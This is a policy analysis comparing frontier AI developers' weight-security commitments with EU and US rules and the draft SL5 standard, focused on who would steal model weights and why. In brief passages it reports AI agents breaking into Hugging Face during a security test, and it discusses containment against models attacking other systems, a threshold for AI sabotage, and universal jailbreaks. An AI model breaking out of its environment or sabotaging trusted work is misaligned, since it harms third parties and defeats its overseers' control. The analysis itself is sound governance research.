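Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a policy that calls for stronger protection of a model's weights once the model has certain dangerous abilities. None of the three policies calls for extra protection for a model that thieves badly want unless it is also dangerous. The companies consider who might steal the weights mainly when deciding how strong the protection should be, and their policies differ on that decision.

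### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model started at ASL-2, which called for security that could probably stop most opportunistic attackers. A model moved up to the ASL-3 Security Standard if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same standard applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

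Despite the matching number, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3. Anthropic defined it by listing the attackers it should and shouldn't stop:

| Covered by ASL-3 | Left out |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
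| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Employees who have that access or can request it |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't greatly increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning applies only to thieves who use the weights themselves. A foreign agency that gains nothing from the model's help with known weapons might still steal it for its programming skills, then lose the copy to somebody who would gain a great deal from that help. Google DeepMind's argument for level 2+ also doesn't address weights that pass from a strong thief to a weak misuser.

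Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from its security standard were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. That day it extended the exclusion to everyone with access to the systems that process the weights, so the standard now covered only employees without that access, who would find theft hardest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons in its list of past changes. A model that helps novices make weapons is dangerous mainly if large numbers of people can use it without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic judged that they didn't significantly affect the risk.

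Jailbreaks are probably the more likely route to misuse, but Anthropic can patch them. If a single employee published the weights, everyone would have access to a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't recall it. Having fewer possible thieves makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the weights afterwards.

The exclusion limited what Anthropic promised, but not necessarily what it did. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, making permissions expire, and planting fake weights to lure intruders. The approval rule hinders insiders with access as well as outsiders.

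Under the 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 before the security was ready, Anthropic would look for a stopgap, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no stopgap was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. The policy required at least ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that substantially helped a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

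### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. For this reason, Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations on its own.

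Under Anthropic's old policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out confidently. The company loosened its commitments just as one of them was getting harder to keep. Its argument about careless competitors may still be right, but it would have been more persuasive if the company had made it earlier.

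The current policy has four thresholds. Two of them lead to a recommendation of security "roughly in line with RAND SL4":

- **New weapons.** With the model's help, a well-resourced team could develop a new chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.
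- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

Anthropic's own plans for these two thresholds don't include SL4. For new weapons, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, to log all critical development work, and to use AI to check those logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

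The other thresholds have no corresponding RAND level. When a model can help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it recommends that the industry take only precautions against opportunistic theft. This is odd, because Anthropic calls its industry recommendations more ambitious than its own plans, and ASL-3 also covers organised criminals and corporate spies. The remaining threshold concerns AI systems that might sabotage the work people trust them with, so its safeguards restrict the AI rather than thieves.

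Where Anthropic recommends SL4, it considers the likely attackers as well as the harm. For automated research, it would match security to the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The security level therefore depends on what a thief would do with the model as well as how capable the thief is. If a rival had accepted the same limits and outsiders could verify that it kept them, its theft of the model would add little danger, however much it wanted the weights. In the expected-harm formula, *H* would be small for that rival even if *a* was large. But a company or state willing to steal the weights has already given a reason to doubt that it respects the limits.

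SL4 may not be high enough for these attackers. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not make even teams backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 should stop most of those states' standard operations but not the few they give the highest priority, and a model that automates AI research would be near the top of any state's priorities. The model therefore seems to need SL5, given Anthropic's own description of the attackers. The 2025 policy at least allowed for this by calling ASL-4 a minimum that might prove too low. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because nobody has yet built SL5 for a company that also has to serve the public. If so, it based the level more on what is feasible than on what is required.

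The definition of automated research also measures something different from what a thief would gain. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI and a new model restored it, the model would stay below the threshold because the overall pace had not increased. A state in the same position could still roughly double the pace of its own research by stealing the model, so it might use one of its best operations to get it. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition is sensible for that hazard but a poor guide to who will try to steal the weights.

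None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns hacking, which the 2025 policy listed as an ability to keep watching. Yet Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The company may well guard such a model closely, but hacking ability by itself does not raise the security level its policy recommends.

Anthropic's idea of hazard, however, includes some concern for national advantage. In principle, the research threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

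Anthropic has committed to delaying development in two situations. If it clearly leads the field with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It remains free to continue if several developers are roughly level and one of them is careless, which is the situation it considers likely enough to prepare for.

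### Google DeepMind's reasons for each level

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous ability and briefly explains why, which makes its choices easier to examine. It uses "level 3" and "level 4" to mean RAND's goals and principles for those levels, not RAND's list of measures, so two companies could both report level 3 with rather different defences.

DeepMind recommends level 2+ for models that greatly assist cyberattacks. States might want the weights, which would suggest SL4, but DeepMind gives more weight to the likely harm, and it expects society to adapt after a theft.

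DeepMind's argument is weak where it assumes that society will know it has to adapt. If a criminal group published the weights, software makers could start using the same model to search their products for flaws the next day. But if a spy agency stole the weights secretly, software makers wouldn't know to respond, and spy agencies are the thieves DeepMind mentions here. The argument works better for theft by states if defenders already have access to a similar model, because they can prepare even if they never hear of the theft. That was partly true of Mythos Preview, which selected defenders used to find thousands of flaws.

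DeepMind also recommends level 2+ for a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It reasons that this kind of harm happens more slowly and that society can defend itself. DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory.

Both of the higher levels are for AI research. DeepMind recommends level 3 once a model has helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, because a thief could use such a model to develop even more powerful ones. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into a company's working methods, which would make the weights alone worth less. This argument is about what the thief would gain, and it assumes that the thief gets only the weights. But an intruder who can copy terabytes of weights unnoticed could probably also copy the code that connects the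 models, since code takes far less space.

Level 4 applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost. DeepMind warns that anybody with enough computers could use such a model to reach far more dangerous abilities quickly. The main threats are therefore theft by states and very large companies, and level 4 is the lowest level that should stop most ordinary state operations. Like Anthropic, DeepMind doesn't explain why a model this valuable would attract only ordinary operations.

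#### When DeepMind's level can fall

Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels may change if a model can do nothing meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security, since stronger protection would then achieve little. It may also accept lower security if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Under another part of the framework, it can accept its existing security as adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar abilities or risks.

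The first exception seems to count closed models that the public can use through a rival's service as "publicly available", because it compares models' security against theft and a model with open weights has none. The exception would be hard to fault if it covered only models whose weights anyone can download. But a thief still has to steal the weights of a closed model, so comparing security with a rival's closed models can lead every company to relax its security at once.

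DeepMind says its recommendations have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. A calculation with invented figures shows how far this is true. Suppose three developers hold equally dangerous models and a thief tries to steal from each developer once. Each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, which better security would cut to 2%.

| Developers with better security | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
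|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 23% |
| All three | 6% |

The first developer to act lowers the risk by about 12 percentage points, and the last by about 17. DeepMind is right that security is more valuable when other developers have it too. Most of the benefit comes from acting together, but the first developer's effort still helps. It helps more if that developer's model is better than the others, because the thief then has no equal substitute, and companies at the frontier are often ahead in some area.

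### OpenAI's controls and the Astra case

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three abilities it tracks most closely: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of them needs the same security controls, including layered defences, access limited to what a job requires, round-the-clock monitoring, outside audits and simulated attacks. The controls should protect against "external and internal adversaries", but OpenAI doesn't identify those adversaries or give a RAND level. Outsiders can't tell whether the High standard is meant to stop a criminal group, a foreign agency or both.

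For self-improvement, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Self-improvement is the only ability for which High requires security controls but not safeguards against misuse by customers. OpenAI describes this level as an early sign that self-improvement may be starting, and wants its security investments to be well advanced before a model reaches the Critical level. So here OpenAI raises the security level partly to prepare for a later model, which makes sense when defences take years to build.

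OpenAI's April 2025 policy required the company to halt further development at the Critical capability level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not yet done. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this gap at the time and called the response to Critical capabilities important.

On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and more monitoring. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

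Eleven days later, some training and testing of Astra had met the strictest requirements, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold, waiting to move to the more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

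Whether OpenAI kept to its policy depends on how one reads it. OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra, but the policy required a halt only until the company had specified Critical controls, and OpenAI could say that its August requirements were those controls. It had also expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August the update was still only planned.

The case also shows that a security level based on tests can come late. Astra's weights already existed when OpenAI discovered that they might need its strictest security. Until then they had presumably been under the High controls, so anyone who stole them in July would have faced weaker defences. OpenAI could have seen the need earlier by considering who would want to steal the model, since a spy agency would want a leading developer's next flagship model whatever its hacking score.

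Much of OpenAI's August work was meant to stop models from attacking other systems, and keeping thieves out was not the main reason for these measures. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. Both purposes call for isolation, because an intruder will struggle to remove several terabytes from a network that a model can't get out of. But they can lead to different priorities. For example, a saved copy of the weights that nobody is running can't attack anyone, but a thief would still want it.

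OpenAI also gives some idea of the burden of its security measures. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. It estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. These figures cover containment as well as protection against theft, but they support the view that delay is a large part of the burden of strong security, and that a company will sometimes accept that delay.

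#### The May 2026 governance framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the older policy remains its basis for handling the most serious risks. The new framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the older policy does: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

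OpenAI's framework divides models into three tiers of risk for each of hacking, weapons and loss of human control. The risk a model poses determines whether OpenAI may release it. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously and requires several people to approve access, but it doesn't say that models in the top tier get more of these protections than models in the bottom tier. It says only that it allocates security resources according to risk.

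### The same ability under three policies

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Level 2+ | High controls |
| Help skilled people develop a new biological weapon | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold | Halt until a standard exists |
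| Carry out severe cyberattacks | No threshold | No threshold | Level 2+ | High controls, or a halt at Critical |
| Speed up AI research substantially | Security research, if the pace of progress doubles | Roughly SL4, if the pace of progress doubles | Level 3 | High controls |
| Fully automate AI research | Security research | Roughly SL4 | Level 4 | Halt until a standard exists |

The policies agree most about models that automate AI research, where the potential harm and the interest from attackers support similar security levels. They disagree more about new biological weapons. DeepMind's only threshold for severe harm from weapons concerns help for people with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only a rich and expert team might not reach any of its thresholds, whereas Anthropic would recommend SL4 for it. The companies differ because they imagine different people using the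 weapon. Anthropic has good reason to set a higher level, since a well-resourced team is more likely to be able to steal the weights itself.

OpenAI's Critical threshold almost describes the unreleased research model discussed earlier. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. A model that made research only 20% faster might reach OpenAI's High threshold but would probably fall below the research thresholds of the other two developers.

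### Valuable models below every threshold

The price forecaster and the ordinary chatbot would be below all these thresholds. Google DeepMind considers such models acceptable for further development and release, and its framework recommends no security level for them. DeepMind adds that other security considerations may lead to stricter protection than the framework specifies. Attacker interest could be one of these considerations, but DeepMind doesn't say what they are or how much protection they add.

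Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a valuable but harmless model stayed at ASL-2 no matter how many corporate spies wanted it. The current policy sets no level of its own for such a model. Anthropic had applied the same reasoning in October 2024, when it removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation because those models hadn't reached potentially harmful thresholds. By September 2026, it was publishing detailed figures on what it called fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used to distil Claude. Anthropic evidently cares a good deal about losing its models' abilities to competitors, but it treats the loss as a matter for its safety policy only if the model is dangerous.

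OpenAI comes closest to protecting models regardless of how dangerous they are. The controls in its governance framework apply to unreleased weights in general, and the laws behind the framework determine which models they cover based partly on how much computing went into them. These laws could therefore cover a large chatbot with no dangerous abilities but might not cover a small, very profitable forecasting model.

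A safety policy can reasonably leave commercial secrets to their owners, but outsiders then learn almost nothing about the protection developers add because of attacker interest. DeepMind writes that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, but nobody outside the company can check by how much, or whether the extra protection goes to its most dangerous models or its most profitable ones.

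Anthropic's reporting rules also let it leave valuable internal models out of its risk reports. It publishes a report every three to six months, and each one must describe the security of every publicly released model. An internal model must be included only if it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports.

The companies have reasonable grounds for some of this secrecy. Anthropic says it may remove details to protect trade secrets or the public, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker. It must disclose that it has removed something, and it shows the complete report to at least 200 employees. It must also bring in an outside reviewer if the report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and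 must publish its findings. OpenAI points to outside audits and certificates for its security programme. These audits can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but they don't establish which class of attacker those procedures would stop.

These answers are good enough for a model that really is harmless, but less so for one that nobody has tested properly. If a company keeps its tests and defences private, outsiders have to trust it about both.

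### Outside assessments

Outside evaluators mostly score companies' policies rather than the protection itself. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave every company a score below 25% for defining acceptable risk. All three policies discussed here now have newer versions or supplements, but the main fault remains, since none of them sets a tolerable yearly chance that a dangerous model will be stolen. Without that figure, a company can't show that SL4 is enough for a given model, or that level 2+ is too little.

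The best recent estimates put OpenAI's and Anthropic's actual security at or just below SL3, a full level short of what Anthropic recommends for a model that automates AI research. If OpenAI built such a model before improving its security, its policy would require a halt unless it decided that its August controls were enough for self-improvement as well as hacking. In the same situation, DeepMind could go ahead if it judged its existing security adequate, for example because its competitors' security was no better. Anthropic would have to explain the risk publicly, but it would have to wait for better security only if it was clearly ahead of its competitors or if they had all contained the risk first.

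## How laws and published standards set the security level

The laws passed so far leave most of the choice of security level to AI developers, and the most detailed standard lets developers decide which models it applies to. Laws are harder to change than a company's own security policy, which the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A common standard would let outsiders compare developers.

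### The European Code's security goal

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of its security rules assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

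The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company that signs it to set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. The attackers named must include those outside government, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The company must take into account "at least the current and expected capabilities of their models" when choosing them.

This goal depends on both the harm a stolen model could do and the attackers it attracts. Signatories have to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and the AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. To say which attackers it expects, a company also has to ask who would want the weights. The model's capabilities matter to both the risk and the attackers' interest.

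However, the Code doesn't specify how capable the attackers are. A goal that left out employees with permission to use the weights, as Anthropic's 2025 standard did, might still satisfy the Code. The goal has to cover states only if the company expects them to attack, which gives a company that wants to avoid the expense of SL4 a reason not to expect them. The Commission's AI Office can at least question the company's choice. It receives a report on each model, normally unredacted, that describes the company's goal and how its defences meet it, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's 2024 report.

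Some defences take years to build, so the Code also requires signatories to plan their security in advance. They must define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and describe the security each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. A company can then increase security in stages as its models improve.

Two provisions concern open weights. A company that plans to publish a model's weights must protect them until it does. This makes sense because a theft during development would give the thief a head start, and because the company might decide not to publish after late tests. The second provision exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Unlike Google DeepMind's exception, this one doesn't count rivals' closed models, so companies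 can't all relax their security by citing one another's models.

The exemption is less clear for a company's retired flagship, because newer open-weight models may be better overall but worse at helping with weapons. If "inferior" refers to overall ability, the old model is exempt even though its theft would add to the danger. If it refers to each dangerous ability separately, the company still has to protect the model. The second reading seems better, because the Code's rules are meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk.

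### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical rules on weight security. They apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

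| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Weight-security duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Level of security required | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about it. A company that published a weak framework and followed it might therefore comply.

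New York originally went further. The version signed in December 2025 required "reasonable" technical, physical and administrative protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that such a duty would give the public recourse against careless companies. American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing a precaution's burden with the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent, so a court could have considered both the harm a stolen model could do and attackers' interest in stealing it. The amended act instead adopts California's approach, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

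#### What the triggers measure

Training compute is a rough measure of a model's general ability. More capable models tend to be both more dangerous and more attractive to thieves, so the 10^26 threshold is a proxy for both hazard and attacker interest and doesn't separate the two. Its main advantage is that a developer can tell before training starts whether the law will apply.

But the threshold may become a poor guide even to general ability. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it now and that analysts expect more than 200 to exceed it by 2030. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so the definition could exclude one of the best models while covering many ordinary ones. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates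 every year, starting by January 2027.

Revenue mostly measures what a company can afford. An extortionist may prefer a rich victim, but a spy agency has no reason to care about a developer's sales. If a start-up with little revenue trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have to publish a short report when it released the model but wouldn't need a framework for securing the weights.

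One of New York's original triggers came closer to measuring attacker interest. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The training cost is roughly what a thief saves, though it is a poor guide to who could use the weights. The amendment removed this trigger.

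#### What counts as a catastrophe

The state laws also account for hazard by requiring companies' frameworks to define thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals stole a model and closely directed its cyberattacks, they might do a billion dollars of damage that the definition doesn't cover.

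Both laws exclude harm from information that people can already get from a source other than a general AI model. An open-weight model with the same dangerous knowledge therefore doesn't lower the risk a company must consider. This prevents companies from using one another's dangerous models to excuse their own, but it may also require strong protection for weights whose theft would add almost nothing to what anyone can download.

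California and Illinois require a company to report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign agency copied the weights for its own research, these laws wouldn't require the developer to tell the state. That is a missed opportunity, because reports of thefts and attempted thefts would be some of the best evidence of who wants the weights.

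The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. An audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own security plan, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the plan was meant to stop the right attackers.

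### The SL5 standard and automated AI research

Lisa Thiergart's task force has published a draft standard for the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, start from RAND's OC5 operations, the ones that the most capable states rank highest. Their main example of a developer that needs SL5 is one approaching full automation of AI research. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

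1. Such a developer will get more and more of its model's economic value from using it for research, rather than from selling access.
2. The model could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI, with huge economic potential and major consequences for the balance of power between countries.
3. States therefore have strong incentives to get such a model, or to stop their rivals from getting one.
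4. The developer should therefore prepare for states' top-priority operations.

This is mainly an argument from attacker interest, because the threat model gives the AI model's economic and strategic value as the reason states would attack. Rapid improvement in AI could be dangerous, but the threat model doesn't estimate deaths or economic damage, or identify which uses of a stolen model would harm the public. An argument from hazard would also have to show, for example, that a thief would use the model to build weapons or would take fewer precautions than its developer.

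The threat doesn't depend much on the claim about economic value, because a state that was behind in AI would want an automated researcher even if its developer still earned most of its money from customers. But the claim helps explain why a company might tolerate SL5. Under the draft, developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, which would be very awkward for a public service but less so for a model used mainly inside the company.

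The standard specifies the defences and the attackers they are meant to stop, but developers can still decide which models get this protection based on the harm a model could do. The standard applies to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds the developer has designated as requiring SL5. One developer could base its thresholds on how much a model helps with biological weapons, and another on how much it speeds up AI research.

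The standard also protects models against tampering and disruption, because a state that can't use a model itself may still want to sabotage a rival's. Thiergart and colleagues would let construction requirements for buildings depend on whether a developer is mainly worried about theft of weights or also about sabotage and the loss of research methods.

#### Preparing before choosing

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to, so it focuses first on buildings, hardware and other requirements that take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without such an effort, AI research will probably be automated before SL5 is available.

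This approach lets a developer begin before it knows how dangerous or attractive its model will be. In the earlier example, moving model C, which was both dangerous and wanted, from SL4 to SL5 prevented 4.5 units of expected harm a year. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it will build such a model, and that SL5 takes three years to prepare from scratch. If it waits until it has the model, the delay adds 13.5 units of expected harm. If it has prepared early and needs only six more months, the delay adds 2.25. Preparing early therefore prevents an expected 0.4 × 11.25 = 4.5 units of harm, and is worthwhile if it costs less than the value of preventing that harm. The probability and preparation times are invented, but the calculation shows why a developer might reasonably build for SL5 without being sure that it will need it.

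Even a prepared developer still bears some of the burden. Each set of machines that handles the most sensitive weights must be in a single building, and large transfers between buildings must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these requirements may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

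Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop these defences and protect America's "strategic AI assets". The phrase again emphasises the models' value to the country. That value is a better reason for public funding than for requiring every company with a valuable model to meet SL5.

### Who should choose the level

RAND's study of governance draws on seven existing American security regimes and 17 interviews. Mitch and colleagues set out four options, three of them with common security requirements:

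| Option | Who sets the requirements | What the level depends on | RAND levels suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce | Training compute | Roughly SL3 to SL4 |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of the government's cloud security programme | Sensitivity of the government's data and harm from tampering | SL1 to SL5 |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Same requirements for all members | None specified |
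| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | The developer's own judgement | None specified |

Mandatory standards would cover general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to defend against attacks by states and undergo regular government testing. Developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would follow a fixed list of baseline measures and have a yearly audit. Those whose models fall below 10^23 would certify their own compliance with the baseline. A separate board could change these thresholds.

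Like the state laws, this option uses training compute as a proxy, but it also specifies a level of protection. Developers of all models in the top tier would have to resist the same class of attacker, much as all nuclear sites above a certain threshold must. A harmless model would still fall in the top tier if training it took enough compute.

Authorisation for federal use would be a sensible way to protect government decisions, but it would do a poor job of protecting the public from stolen weights, because the security required would depend on how officials use a model rather than on the harm a thief could do with it. An ordinary chatbot would need the equivalent of SL5 if officials used it to analyse top-secret intelligence, because someone who tampered with it could mislead them. A model that could help make a biological weapon wouldn't need any authorisation unless its developer wanted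 the government as a customer.

Mitch and colleagues expect mandatory standards to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. They think the burden may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and suggest lighter options for people who think the risks are smaller. For the most hazardous models, the government has the better claim to set the minimum security level, because the public would bear most of the loss. Developers know more about their own systems, which is a reason to let them choose the defences but not to let them decide which attackers those defences must stop. Industry certification has another weakness, because a consortium might lose members if its requirements were too strict.

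### What governments know about attackers

A developer may detect attacks on its own network, but it can't see a foreign government's instructions to its spies or what the hackers behind them are doing elsewhere. Mitch and colleagues think governments can help most by providing strategic intelligence about whether and how seriously states are targeting frontier models. One industry expert complained to them that the government shares too many technical details that companies can get for themselves and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend.

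Better assessments would help a developer decide whether to expect OC3, OC4 or OC5 operations. To provide them, Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government explicitly list threats to AI developers among its intelligence priorities. It could also grant security clearances to some company staff, or write short declassified summaries that leave out how it obtained the information. Clearances allow fuller discussion but limit whom the recipients can tell, which is a problem if the engineers who run the defences aren't cleared.

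Information should also go the other way. In one example, intelligence agencies discover a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at AI companies, and a liaison agency warns the companies' security teams. Each company searches its systems and reports what it finds, even if it finds nothing. The agency pools the reports without naming the companies, then gives more details to those that were targeted. Reports of finding nothing help show whether attackers want one company's models or are targeting every company.

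Government agencies can also test a developer's systems by attacking them as a particular state would, with the help of classified intelligence. One American agency tested a government department this way for about eight months. Such tests could improve estimates of how often attacks succeed at each security level, a figure nobody has published, but they would help less in estimating how often a state will try.

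But governments often do this badly. Companies told Mitch and colleagues that some of the information they receive is irrelevant and that too many agencies are involved. In a 2019 survey of companies that use threat intelligence, at most 18% named a government programme as their main source. More information can make security worse if it distracts staff from important warnings.

### The burden on small firms

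A security requirement that a large developer can easily afford may keep a small one out of the market. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see American rules for handling classified and defence information as a serious barrier to government work. Small firms often have no security team and must keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training after they first comply, and some give up defence contracts altogether.

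The proposed baseline for AI might create a similar problem. Mitch and colleagues suggest basing it on SL3, and even the lowest tier would have to meet it. That would be demanding for a start-up whose small chatbot can do little harm, even though the firm could certify its own compliance.

Lower fines for small firms wouldn't completely solve this. Under the proposal, fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, but the total might be capped at about 2% of a company's yearly revenue. With that cap, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay at most about $400,000, which could well be less than the cost of SL3. The start-up might lose less money by paying the fine than by meeting SL3, unless the regulator used its power to suspend the firm's training or releases.

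The state laws exempt small firms to avoid burdening them, while the European Code lets them give less detail in their reports. Exemptions are reasonable when a small firm's model is harmless. But thieves gain the same dangerous abilities from a small firm's model as from an equally capable one at a large firm, and the small firm's model may be easier to steal. For small firms with dangerous models, a government can instead make protection cheaper, for example by offering free security tests and training.

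### Two models under each rule

Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a profitable but harmless chatbot, and a university has a small protein-design model that could help someone make a toxin. Criminals might want to steal the chatbot, but few capable attackers would want the protein-design model.

| Rule | Profitable chatbot | University protein designer |
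|---|---|---|
| European Code | Presumed covered, unless a downloadable model is better | Not covered |
| State laws | Not covered | Not covered |
| SL5 standard | Only if the developer designates it | Only if the developer designates it |
| RAND's mandatory option | Baseline near SL3 | Not covered |
| RAND's federal authorisation | Depends on the government's data | Only if an agency uses it |
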